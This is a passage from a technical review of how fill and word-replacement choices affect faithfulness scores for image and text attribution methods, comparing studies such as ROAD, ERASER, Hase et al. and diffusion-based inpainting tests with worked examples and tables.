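| MNIST (digits) | Saliency | Relevance propagation | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | Relevance propagation | Relevance propagation | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet (photos) | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

Eight of the twelve searches were for settings that would move a lower-ranked method into first place, and three of them succeeded. On the chest X-rays, any of the three methods could rank first. Relevance propagation started with the best (lowest) score, 21.31, but its score rose to around 26 in the settings that favoured its rivals, while those rivals scored just under 20. The winning margins between saliency and KernelSHAP were only 0.38 and 0.40 on 500 images, so the order of those two is unclear.

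None of the searches displaced saliency from first place on ImageNet, but the one favouring KernelSHAP cut saliency's lead over it from 3.79 to 0.45. Even the original lead was small, at about 0.017 per step over the test's 224 steps. Wickstrøm and colleagues also used only 100 ImageNet photos, because larger images take longer to test. Saliency's repeated wins are therefore weaker evidence of a stable ranking than they seem.

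Some score changes are unrelated to the quality of the attributions. Since the score adds up the outputs of all steps, larger patches mean fewer steps and a lower total. On MNIST, the search favouring KernelSHAP multiplied all three methods' scores by about 0.48 and left their order unchanged, which is roughly what doubling the patch size would do. The search for a single method's best score has the same weakness. It cut saliency's score on ImageNet from 124.93 to 37.53, but larger patches could account for much of the drop.

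This can distort the literature even if nobody cheats. A research team that tries a few settings while developing a method, and keeps those where it does well, is doing the same search by hand. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest averaging each method's rank over all reasonable settings, which leaves less room for such choices.

### Reversals within sampling error

A reversal means little if the two methods were practically tied under both fills. A recent example is *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), which compared six attribution methods and random ordering on 116 test scans. The model was a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Only the way of removing patches changed, while the model, heatmaps and scoring stayed the same.

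The "black" and "white" fills were respectively darker and brighter than anything in the test scans. The minimum-intensity fill used the darkest value in each scan. Another test used attention masking, which hides patches from the transformer instead of replacing them. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Gradient attention rollout traces how information flows between patches in a transformer, weighting this flow by the gradient.

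| Removal | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 (0.338–0.356) | 0.346 (0.340–0.353) | 0.355 (0.348–0.363) |
| Minimum intensity | 0.323 (0.304–0.342) | 0.327 (0.311–0.342) | 0.476 (0.438–0.514) |
| White | 0.332 (0.314–0.350) | 0.342 (0.327–0.357) | 0.409 (0.383–0.435) |
| Attention masking | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) |

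Rollout ranks first with a black fill, and Grad-CAM ranks first with minimum-intensity and white fills. Poolpol and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking depends on the fill, but the largest gap between the two methods is 0.010, and their intervals overlap heavily in every row.

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real reversal, because both methods were tested on the same scans and the difference between them on each scan may vary much less than the scores themselves. Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the bounds for the three classes instead of combining the errors, which makes the intervals too wide, by a factor of about 1.7 if the classes are equally uncertain. The intervals would still overlap after this correction, so showing a real reversal would require comparing the methods scan by scan.

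The evidence is stronger that the choice of baseline changes the gap between attribution methods and random ordering. With the black fill, rollout beats random ordering by 0.009, and the intervals of all six methods overlap with that of random ordering. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scores slightly worse than random ordering, at 0.358. With minimum intensity or attention masking, all six methods are clearly better than random ordering, and rollout's lead grows to 0.149 and 0.176 respectively. With the white fill, only Grad-CAM and rollout are clearly better.

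Black and minimum-intensity fills both leave a dark patch and would look much the same to a person, but they affect the model very differently. The extreme black value lowers the model's confidence about equally fast whichever patches are replaced first, so even a good attribution can do little better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues say this happens because the fill creates an input that is unfamiliar to the model.

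Blücher and colleagues found the same pattern across their 40 set-ups. When the most relevant patches are removed first, the methods' curves lie further apart in set-ups where the output holds up well under random removal (correlation 0.88). When the least relevant patches are removed first, the curves lie closer together in those set-ups (correlation −0.92), because an output that stays high under random removal leaves little room for any method's curve to be higher. Changing the fill can therefore bring all the methods' curves close together, so that their order depends on small differences.

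Methods whose scores are far apart tend to keep their order. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) compared RISE, integrated gradients and their own method, Ra-NEM, on ConvNeXt. They used the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better.

| Attribution method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
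| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order with every fill, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM to do well on this kind of test with all three fills, which helps explain why it always ranks first. A reversal was also unlikely because the experiment compared only three methods and their scores were far apart.

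Even with a fixed fill, the ranking of attribution methods varies from one image to the next. Gevaert and colleagues measured this on eight image datasets and found low agreement between images for most scores, with insertion among the least consistent. They therefore recommend statistical tests before drawing conclusions about a whole dataset. The natural test for a suspected reversal is to average the two methods' score difference over all images and check whether it is clearly positive with one fill and clearly negative with the other.

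## Replacing words when scoring language models

A tester can delete a word from a sentence and close the gap, whereas removed pixels in an image must be filled with some colour. Deletion also has side effects, because the shorter sentence is a different input. There are several alternatives to deletion because a language model processes text in stages. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and adds information about the token's position. In a transformer, attention then passes information between the tokens. A tester can change the text itself or intervene at one of the later stages.

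### Six ways to remove a word

Suppose a tester removes "warm" and "funny" from "a warm, clever, funny film".

| Replacement | What the model receives | Grammar | Length and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out | "a clever film" | Sometimes survives, often turns into fragments | Shorter, and later words move forward |
| Mask or padding token | "a ___, clever, ___ film" | Gaps in the sentence | Unchanged |
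| Zero embedding | The same gaps, each holding a list of zeros | Gaps in the sentence | Unchanged |
| Hiding from attention | The remaining words, which get no information from the hidden ones | Gaps in the sentence | Unchanged |
| Random word | "a table, clever, of film" | Usually broken | Unchanged |
| Word from a language model | "a short, clever, French film" | Usually intact | Usually unchanged |

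The mask token suits models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to predict masked words. But this training typically masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*), while a removal test can mask nearly all of them. GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next word, has no mask or padding token, so Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025, *Normalized AOPC*) replaced removed tokens with its end-of-text token.

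Testers can replace words with zero embeddings in any model whose embeddings they can edit. *XU-RS* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, does this and leaves the sequence length and attention settings unchanged. But no real word has an embedding of zeros, so the input is unfamiliar in a different way. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer version that sets only some of the numbers in each embedding to zero, and how many depends on the word's importance score.

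The last two rows are the text equivalents of marginal and conditional fills. Like an inpainting model, a language model can restore the evidence, for instance by replacing "funny" with "hilarious". Some testers instead have the language model insert evidence for another answer, so the replacements are not meant to be neutral. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a fine-tuned model to rewrite the highest-ranked words so that the prediction changes, and the best attribution is the one that needs the fewest changes.

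### One sentence under two replacements

A toy model shows how cutting and masking affect the two standard text scores. It gives "warm" a sentiment value of 0.3, "clever" 0.2, "funny" 0.5, and the other two words and the mask token 0. Its output for "positive" is 0.5 plus the average value of the tokens it receives. The full sentence averages 0.2, so the output is 0.70. The explanation selects "warm" and "funny".

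| | Cutting out | Mask token |
|---|---|---|
| Output without the selected words | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Output with only the selected words | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.20 | 0.04 |

Deleting the other three words stops them from diluting "warm" and "funny", so the output rises above its original value and sufficiency becomes negative. The choice of replacement changes sufficiency by 0.24 but comprehensiveness by only 0.03.

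Sufficiency is more sensitive than comprehensiveness to the choice of baseline because most of its input is baseline. Suppose a model averages the values of all the words in a review and assigns each mask a slightly negative value of −0.1. In a 100-word review with ten selected words, the sufficiency test masks the other 90, and those masks lower the output by 0.09. The comprehensiveness test masks only the ten selected words, and those masks lower the output by 0.01, a ninth as much.

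The replacement does not change which pair of words scores best in this toy model, because every pair leaves the same number of words and a mask has the same value wherever it appears. In the linear image model, by contrast, the fill affects each pixel differently. For text explanations of equal length, a ranking reversal requires something the toy model lacks, such as words that change each other's meaning.

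### From ERASER to a comparison of replacements

*ERASER*, the benchmark that made the two scores standard, removes words by deleting them. For methods that score every token, it removes or keeps the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. It also reports scores for random rankings, averaged over ten runs. The table shows two of its seven datasets: movie reviews, which average 774 tokens, and e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the inputs average 16 tokens.

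| Attribution method | Reviews, comprehensiveness | Reviews, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME scores best in all four columns. On e-SNLI, attention weights score better than random rankings on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Some scores on other datasets are negative, as in the toy example. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's sufficiency is −0.154, so the model was more confident with a few fragments than with the whole passage. *ERASER* tried only one way of removing words, so its results cannot show how much cutting words out affected these scores.

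In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways to replace tokens: deleting them, substituting the mask token, setting their embeddings to zero, hiding them from attention, and averaging the prediction over words proposed by a language model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. The removed tokens were the same for every replacement, so they took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of a less familiar input.

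Replacing words with the mask token and hiding them from attention did best. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token. With RoBERTa on the same data, cutting words out was up to 4.7 points less accurate than hiding them from attention. Replacing words with ones from a language model regularly did more than 10 points worse than the best option.

That last result is weak evidence that words chosen by a language model produce unfamiliar text. If the model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", the sentence is ordinary, but the correct label has changed. Accuracy falls because the replacement added evidence for the other class. Accuracy under random removal therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and misleading content, and misleading content is likely the larger factor when the replacements are fluent.

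Hase and colleagues also gave a new reason to worry about unfamiliar inputs. They argued that, for a single trained model, replacing words clearly causes the drop in confidence. But people expect the drop to reflect what the model learned from data. If masks never appeared in training, the model's response to them depends partly on its random initial weights, and so does the faithfulness score.

### Training text models on masked words

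As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added an incomplete copy of every example to the training batches, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. In a test with BERT on SNLI, it made the model up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete inputs and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements. They left out replacement words from a language model, which required too much computation to use in training.

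The training also changed which attribution method scored better on SNLI, LIME or Anchors, which searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when the rest of the text varies. With ordinary models, Anchors had the better (lower) sufficiency score, at 11.9 percentage points against 20.0 for LIME. With models trained on incomplete text, LIME scored better, at 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. Both gaps exceed the reported 95% confidence intervals. Every test hid words from attention, so the reversal comes from the models and not the replacement. The first ranking may have been an artefact of unfamiliar inputs, or the retrained models may use words differently.

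Madsen and colleagues extended this training to any amount of masking. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch intact and masking between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the other half. Accuracy on intact text did not fall, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

Two checks tested whether masked text had become familiar to the model. When every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a model that handles masked text properly should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models passed this check after masked fine-tuning but not after ordinary fine-tuning. The second check statistically compared the model's internal activations on each masked test example with those on randomly masked validation data. By this measure, masked inputs were consistently familiar only after masked fine-tuning, apart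 from a few datasets at 100% masking.

With these models, Madsen and colleagues masked tokens from most to least important, recomputing the attribution at each step. They scored each method by how much faster performance fell than under random masking, as a percentage of the fastest possible fall. On SST-2, with the signs of the attributions ignored, leave-one-out scored 54.9%, integrated gradients 45.3%, saliency 40.4% and gradient times input 23.5%. Leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion, uses the same mask as the test, so part of its lead may come from the shared baseline. Madsen and colleagues considered the score invalid for ordinarily fine-tuned models and did not repeat the comparison on them, so their results do not show whether masked training changed the ranking.

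It is less clear how well fine-tuning on incomplete inputs works for large language models. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replaced words in medical questions with a placeholder and measured how far the frequencies of Llama-3.1-8B's answers shifted from those on intact questions. After fine-tuning on incomplete questions, the shift on the MedQA dataset was still 0.17, where zero means no shift. A brain-scan classifier trained in a similar way had a shift of only 0.00067. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but fine-tuning clearly did not make the placeholder neutral for Llama.

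### Changing only the replacement in newer models

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how the choice of replacement affects text results. It tests seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. Its version of the sufficiency test keeps the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranks highest and either deletes the rest or replaces them with words from other examples, excluding words that give away the label. The result is then compared with those from 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of these that the attribution beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

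For attributions based on attention weights, changing the replacement moved the win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. The median change was about 3 points, and the largest was 44.

Neither cutting words nor replacing them with random ones always gave lower win rates. On IMDB's long film reviews, Llama 3.2's win rate for attention rose from 71.3% with cutting to 91.8% with random words. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that cutting most of a long review damages the input badly, while random words preserve its length. On e-SNLI's short sentences, the same model's win rate for attention fell from 86.4% with cutting to 42.6% with random words.

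The order of the two attribution methods in the study could change too. The table shows win rates, with higher values better.

| Model and task | Replacement | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Cutting out | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Random words | 42.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | Cutting out | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | Unknown-word token | 12.9% | 22.0% |
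| GPT-2, SST-2 | Padding token | 13.4% | 21.6% |

For Llama 3.2, attention's lead over the gradient is within the margin of error when words are cut, but the gradient leads by 41 points when they are replaced with random words. This seems closer to a near tie becoming a clear win than to a full reversal. The GPT-2 results come from only 100 sentences, and both methods do far worse than random selection with either token. Basu and Chakraborty say that masking produces degenerate outputs in models of this type, so the ranking of the two methods in those rows may mean little.

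Changing the prompt can have just as large an effect. On SST-2 with GPT-2, attention beat the gradient by 10.7 points with a standard prompt and lost by 11.8 with a shorter one. If an experiment changes both the prompt and the replacement, it is therefore impossible to tell which one caused a reversal.

This evidence covers only two attribution methods. Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their tests on the larger models because it needed too much memory, and they do not break down their BERT results for four methods by replacement. No text experiment here matches the image experiments that ranked more than 15 methods while changing only the fill, so it is unclear how often changing the replacement alone reorders a larger group of methods.

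Many studies use a single replacement. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests attributions on six models. It replaces tokens to keep the text length stable and warns that results are comparable only under identical perturbations. Sufficiency sometimes does not distinguish between attribution methods. In *DePass* (2025), which masks tokens, all the methods had similar sufficiency scores, partly because most of them found the few tokens needed for the prediction.

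### Why raw scores do not compare across models

Even with a fixed replacement, the best possible score depends on the model. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that each take four inputs, all equal to 1, and output 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Removing the first model's inputs one at a time in the best order lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The best average for the second is 0.90, because one input contributes 0.7 of its output. Both orders are perfect explanations of their models, but the second gets a higher comprehensiveness score.

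Edin and colleagues found similar differences in real models. On short Yelp reviews, they masked words in every possible order to find the highest and lowest scores that any ranking could reach. The upper limit averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model and poor for the second. Their correction rescales each score to its position between the limits:

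normalised score = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so the search keeps only the most promising partial orders. On BERT, it took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens.

Normalisation often changed which model looked most faithful but rarely changed the order of attribution methods within a model. On longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between raw and normalised sufficiency was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. The high correlation for methods is expected because they all share the same limits on any one text, so their order can change only when the tester averages over texts with different limits.

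Edin and colleagues list Hase and colleagues' study among eleven that compare raw scores across models. In that study, LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points when the models were trained on incomplete text. But the best score that Hase and colleagues' search method could find also fell, from 72.8 to 47.8. As a share of that best score, LIME's score rose slightly, from 71% to 76%. The lower raw score is therefore not evidence that LIME explains the retrained models less faithfully.

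However, normalisation does not solve the baseline problem. Edin and colleagues calculated the limits by masking tokens, and deleting the tokens instead would change both the limits and the scores between them.

### When the model can answer without the text

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that removal tests are unreliable for large language models. They mainly discuss self-explanations, in which a model gives reasons for its own answer, but the objection applies equally to attributions. A removal test assumes that the answer depends on the text in the prompt. A large language model may instead answer from knowledge stored in its weights, or keep predicting a sentiment after the tester has removed every word that expresses one. It may also refuse to answer when the altered text looks strange.

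The best reply is that an unchanged answer can be a valid result, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. If an explanation attributes the answer to certain words and removing them changes nothing, those words were probably not the reason for the answer, and the test has correctly identified the explanation as unfaithful.

This reply works if the model was answering from memory all along, but not if it took the answer from the passage and used memory only after the passage was removed, because in that case the explanation was right about the original answer. Suppose a passage names Paris as the capital of France. If the model still answers "Paris" after the tester masks the word, the result fits both possibilities. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" is more informative, because if the answer changes to "Lyon", the model was using the passage.

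Two controls reduce the problem. One is to run the prompt with no input text, as Basu and Chakraborty do. If the model is almost as confident in its answer without the text, the example is of little use for testing which words mattered. The other is to compare against random removal, which helps with refusals. A refusal lowers the probability of the original answer and so looks like a successful removal, but if removing random words causes refusals just as often, they don't improve the attribution's result relative to random removal. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests with cutting, attributions did worse than random selection in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, which could not have been seen from raw scores alone.

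## The view that removed features need realistic replacements

Covering part of a photo with grey removes evidence, but it also gives the classifier an image unlike those it was trained on. Suppose its confidence in "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a grey square covers the dog's face. Some of that fall may come from the missing face and some from the strange square, and a deletion score doesn't separate the two. Researchers who favour realistic replacements argue that a plausible fill would not itself lower the classifier's confidence, so any remaining fall would measure only the lost evidence.

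In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) removed randomly chosen pixels from photos by deleting them, blurring them or replacing them with the mean colour. A person could still see most of each scene, but a ResNet and a vision transformer changed their predictions. Some of the new predictions, such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain", had nothing to do with the photo.

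### Class information in the shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) raises a second objection to filling removed pixels with grey, which is that the shape of the grey area can reveal the class. The paper introduces Remove and Debias (ROAD) to reduce this mask leakage.

They analyze a version of the deletion test in which a new classifier trains on images whose highest-ranked pixels have already been removed. If the attribution found the important pixels, the new classifier should do badly. But the test can give a good attribution a bad score when, for example, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so the tester greys them out. The new classifier then learns to infer the answer from the position of the grey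 pixels, and its accuracy stays high.

Rong and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that A reveals about B. Let C be the class, M the mask (the map of which pixels are missing) and x′ the image after filling. The information that x′ and M together hold about C can be added up in two ways, starting with either the mask or the image:

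I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′).

The vertical bar means "once this is known". Rearranging gives

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the outcome of the test, because it limits how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the feature information, which is what someone who already knows the mask can learn about the class from the remaining pixels. The test should measure this term. The second term is the mask information, which comes from the shape of the hole alone. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is how much more someone who already has the filled image could learn about the class from the mask. If the fill is an unmistakable grey, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the mitigator is zero and the outcome includes all of the mask information.

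In the left-or-right task, the mask reveals the class completely, which is worth 1 bit, and the remaining pixels add nothing. With a grey fill, the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the new classifier can be right every time. With a fill that hides the hole perfectly, the mitigator rises to 1 bit, so the outcome is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the classifier can only guess. An outcome between these two gives a range for the best possible accuracy. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit means the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time.

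Rong and colleagues measured how much real masks leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They computed masks with eight attribution methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that keeps only positive signals) and three variants of each that combine results from many noisy copies of the image. They then trained a ResNet-18 to predict the class from the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with one set of masks, compared with 85% for a classifier that received full images. A second small network identified almost perfectly which pixels a mean-colour fill had replaced, so the mitigator was close to zero.

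The 80% figure applies to a classifier that has learned to read masks. An ordinary deletion test runs the original model, which has had no such training, so it should be less exposed to the problem. It may still be affected, because a grey hole with the outline of a dog looks somewhat like a dog. Blücher and colleagues found that, with simple fills, a ResNet50 stayed more confident in its original prediction when the removed pieces followed the outlines of objects. They link this to mask leakage.

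### Filling holes from neighbouring pixels

ROAD fills in each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12, so the weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values are unknown too, so ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1) so that a model cannot detect the fill by its smoothness. The filled area looks like a blurred continuation of its surroundings.

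Rong and colleagues judged the fill mainly by whether the attribution methods ranked the same when features were removed most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF). With the mean colour and a newly trained classifier, the rankings differed. Among integrated gradients and its three variants, the SmoothGrad variant came last under MoRF and first under LeRF. With the noisy linear fill, it came first under both, and the other three also ranked the same under both.

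The table shows the correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings of all eight methods. It includes a second dataset, Food-101, which has larger photos of 101 kinds of dish. It also includes a fill from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator.

| Dataset and classifier | Mean colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly trained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
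| CIFAR-10, original | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, newly trained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, original | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

ROAD combines the noisy linear fill with the original classifier. Rong and colleagues left out retraining because, with this fill, it barely changed the rankings on CIFAR-10 and took more than 100 times as long.

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is large, but on Food-101 ROAD did worse than filling with the mean colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves on Food-101 nearly coincide, so tiny differences can change the ranking. That may well explain the result, but it means the main evidence for ROAD comes from one dataset of very small photos.

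The GAN results also fit the theory poorly. On CIFAR-10, the GAN fill looked the most natural and hid the mask best, yet it produced less agreement than the blurrier linear fill in three of the four rows. Rong and colleagues noticed that it invented details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and left visible artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. A fill that hides the mask can evidently still be a poor replacement if it adds content.

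Agreement between the two orders also does not prove that a ranking is right. In a linear model, MoRF and LeRF agree perfectly under any fixed fill, yet changing the fill can change which method ranks first. Rong and colleagues themselves doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, because one method may be good at finding the important pixels and another at finding the irrelevant ones.

### ROAD on other models and datasets

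Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, concluded that ROAD does no better than simple fills when tested on more varied models and data. They compared eight attribution methods on a ResNet-18 that classifies aerial photos and an Inception-v4 (another convolutional network) that classifies food, using both removal orders on each, for four set-ups in total. The rankings of the methods did not correlate strongly between any two set-ups, either with ROAD or with a simpler removal method.

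This is weaker evidence against ROAD than it sounds. Duan and colleagues call a correlation strong only above 0.8, and the roughly 0.6 that Rong and colleagues reported would fail that standard too. Also, four of the six pairs of set-ups compare different networks trained on different photos. An attribution method may be more faithful to one network than to another, in which case a good fill should not make the rankings match. Only the other two pairs, which change just the removal order, test what ROAD was designed to fix. The Food-101 results from Rong and colleagues are stronger evidence against ROAD, because with the same model and data, filling with the mean colour produced more agreement than ROAD did.

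Duan and colleagues also object that ROAD replaces old values with new ones instead of removing anything, so the new values are not guaranteed to be neutral. They propose combining rankings from many set-ups.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that smoothing the attribution maps beforehand still improved most ROAD scores, which suggests that the shape of the mask still matters. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) objects that ROAD's linear fill depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images. In a table, neighbouring columns might be age and postcode, and averaging them would be meaningless.

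ROAD remains in use. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports it in both removal orders, alongside a score with a mean-colour fill, so readers can check whether a result depends on the removal order or the fill. *H-Sets* (2026) reports only the MoRF order on the grounds that both orders give the same results, but the correlations of 0.58 and −0.03 in the table do not support that claim.

### Measuring how much a fill disturbs the model

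A fill that looks natural to a person may still disturb a model, and an unnatural-looking fill may leave it undisturbed. Blücher and colleagues therefore measure reliability from the model's output. Their score, reference-out-of-model-scope, is the area under the curve of the model's confidence in its original prediction as patches are removed in random order. They used the same area to compare the effects of fill and patch count. The score equals that of random ordering in a deletion test with the same fill, so it needs no extra computation when a tester already runs that control. A high value means that the model can still use the remaining parts of the image.

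They track confidence in the original class because a model's highest confidence in *any* class can be misleading. If the fill contains a duck, the model may assign high confidence to "duck", and if it is a grid of flat patches, to "checkerboard". The highest confidence then rises even though the model no longer recognises the original object.

Fills from a diffusion model consistently scored highest on two versions of ResNet50. Patches from other training photos scored low, even though every pixel in them is real. Blücher and colleagues explain that the classifier gets contradictory information from the patches and the rest of the photo. A realistic fill must therefore fit its surroundings as well as look natural on its own.

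The results also depended on how the model was trained. The second ResNet50 was trained on images with heavier random alterations. It stayed confident even when mean-coloured patches covered much of the photo, apparently because it had learned to ignore flat areas. Such a model has much less need for a realistic fill.

The reliability score also helped to resolve the conflicting rankings from Blücher and colleagues' 40 set-ups. Among the set-ups with high scores, the MoRF rankings agreed fully. Across all 40, the correlation between the score and agreement with the most common ranking was 0.79 for MoRF, higher than for the fill or the number of patches. For LeRF it was only 0.45. Some of the agreement among the highest-scoring set-ups may reflect their similarity, since they are likely to share the diffusion fill or the more robust ResNet50.

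However, the model's confidence may be high either because the fill doesn't disturb the model or because it restores the evidence that the tester removed. A fill that restored every original pixel would get the highest reliability score but would be useless for a deletion test.

A comparison with a vision transformer partly answers this worry, because a transformer can process an image with patches left out and nothing filled in. Blücher and colleagues found that the diffusion fill affected the transformer's confidence in nearly the same way as leaving the patches out, and that activations inside the network were also similar. If the diffusion model had been restoring much of the missing evidence, confidence should have stayed higher with the fill than without the patches. This is probably the best evidence that a generative fill can be neutral, but it covers only patches removed at random,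 whereas a deletion test targets the patches that matter most.

The diffusion fill also became less reliable when the removed pieces had irregular outlines that followed the image's contents, because such pieces are harder to blend into their surroundings. An attribution that neatly outlines an object creates a hole with this kind of outline.

### Steering the fill towards another class

The diffusion model in those tests received no instructions about what to paint. Other researchers control the content of the fill so that it cannot easily restore the original class.

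In *IBO*, Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to repaint the regions that a heatmap ranked highest in microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contain breast cancer. They trained the model only on healthy tissue, so it should replace cancer with plausible healthy tissue. They tested seven attribution methods, most of them variants of Grad-CAM, on 100 tumour images and a ResNet50 classifier with 98.6% accuracy.

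They compared each fill's ranking of the seven methods with a reference ranking based on how well the heatmaps overlapped with tumours that experts had outlined. The healthy-tissue fill put five methods in the same position as the reference (71%). The other fills, including ROAD's, matched it on at most three (reported as 42%). The table shows the overlap (higher is better) and the deletion scores for two of the fills (lower is better).

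| Attribution method | Overlap with tumour | Healthy tissue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Grad | 0.690 | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.648 | 0.599 | 0.536 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.647 | 0.601 | 0.590 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.646 | 0.606 | 0.536 |
| Score-CAM | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.609 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.565 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.426 | 0.862 | 0.851 |

Five of the methods are practically tied in the reference ranking, with overlaps between 0.644 and 0.648. Full-Grad ranks first and Eigen-CAM last under all six fills in the study, including plain black. The difference between 71% and 42% therefore comes entirely from the order of the five tied methods. Overlap with a tumour is also a doubtful standard for faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on tissue outside the tumour.

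Afshar and colleagues also measured how different the altered images looked from the originals. After they repainted the first and most important region, the difference was 0.038 for healthy tissue, 0.070 for blur and 0.078 for ROAD's fill. They treat a small difference as a sign that the image is still familiar to the model. But a fill that left the tumour untouched would produce a difference of zero, so this measure has the same weakness as the reliability score.

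Cohen and colleagues steer the fill with text. Their test has four steps:

1. Find the classifier's second choice for the photo, such as "wolf" for a picture of a husky.
2. Mask the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of the image, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
3. Have Stable Diffusion, an image generator that follows written prompts, repaint the masked area with the name of the second choice as the prompt.
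4. Count a success only if the classifier's top prediction changes to that class.

The last step excludes accidental changes to classes such as "jigsaw puzzle". Each success also has a weight, which is lower when the attribution method attributes the new prediction to pixels that were neither repainted nor already important for the second choice.

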